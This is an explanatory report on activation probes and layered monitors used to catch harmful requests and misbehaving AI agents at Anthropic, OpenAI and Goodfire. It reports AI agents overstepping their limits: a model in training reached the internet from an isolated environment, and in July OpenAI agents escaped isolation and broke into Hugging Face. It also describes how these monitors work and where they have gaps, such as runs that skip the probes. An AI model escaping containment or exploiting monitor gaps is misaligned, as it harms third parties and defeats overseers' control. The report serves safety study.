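The researchers tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the final score would have led to a refusal for 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated, and the probe would have been unusable if it had refused all of that traffic itself.

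Cunningham and colleagues report that the system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a single large classifier on everything. Part of this reduction comes from a newer, more efficient classifier. The probe's contribution is clearer in a comparison with an earlier two-stage system, in which a small language model did the screening. Screening took about 77% of that system's computation, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Replacing the screening model with a probe that needs almost no computation leaves 23% of the total, and sending on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces that to about 13%, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

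The probe needed special training because the labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, giving z̄_t at token t, and weight the loss on each token by

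w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

If 99 positions have an average score of −4 and one has a score of 4, that one position gets about 97% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless one, the single high score dominates the loss, so training pushes it down strongly. This matches the system's behavior, since one high score is enough to interrupt a reply. The averaging also protects against stray tokens.

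Either change alone improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped. An all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks. That was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is another reason to have a second stage.

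Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe and Haiku ranked the attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe detects different signs of harm. The researchers chose the weights for these combinations on the test data, which may have slightly inflated the results, but equal weights did almost as well. Scores from ordinary traffic don't show how reliable any of these monitors is against deliberate evasion or tampering, so that needs separate tests.

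Reading every layer would take much more computation with SAEs than with linear probes. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions, the size that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, an all-layer linear probe needs about 188,000 multiplications per token. Computing 32,768 latents at every layer would need about 6.2 billion, more than running a separate classifier with four billion parameters. A developer could greatly reduce this number by selecting latents in advance, but might drop the ones for rare kinds of harm.

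Cunningham and colleagues compare their probe with separate language models and mention classifiers built on SAE latents only as related work, so Anthropic's choice doesn't show that SAE probes did worse in a direct comparison. Anthropic did know of the option, because it had tested such classifiers on biology prompts in 2024. Booth reports that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

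### OpenAI's random sample

OpenAI uses activation probes to look for misconduct by its own models, such as deception and unauthorised actions. The probes are the first layer of a four-layer system that OpenAI made public on 29 October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even if this produces false alarms. In the second layer, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail. In the most sensitive settings, a final automated check compares the transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

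OpenAI also sends the language model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The sample is a sensible precaution against the kind of gap that absorption causes. If the probes missed every case of a new kind of misconduct, the sample would have about a 51% chance of including at least one case after 14 cases and a 95% chance after 59, though the language model would still have to recognise it.

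However, the sample could nearly double the second layer's work. If OpenAI's probes flagged 5.5% of activity, as Anthropic's do, the sample would add another 4.7%. It could also take a long time to find the first case of a very rare problem.

OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the language model, so the system's published successes are weak evidence that the probes work. In September 2026, during a training run, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. If that run bypassed the probes, as such runs do now, the language model detected the access.

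OpenAI also replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The current monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the real incident happened.

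### Goodfire after Rakuten

Goodfire now relies less on SAEs for monitoring. The reward-hacking detectors it announced in September 2026 are probes on activations. In February, the company had also withdrawn the demonstration interface and API described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Companies retire demonstrations for many reasons, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about how well the method works.

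Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, defends the claim in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that concepts are linearly decodable, meaning that a linear readout can recover them from the activations. He thinks models use groups of related directions, such as a small space for the days of the week inside a larger one for calendar time. He rejects the simpler picture he associates with SAEs, in which a model holds separate concepts at right angles to one another. A linear probe depends only on linear decodability, but an SAE monitor that relies on one latent also depends on the SAE's dictionary dividing up concepts in roughly the way the model does.

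Mallagundla and Patel attribute to Goodfire the advice not to use SAEs for concepts known in advance. That advice would seem to apply to the Rakuten monitor, which detects phone numbers and addresses, even though SAE probes beat the other probes there. A developer in Rakuten's position, with no real training data and many messages in a language the model handles less well, would still have good reason to test both kinds of probe.
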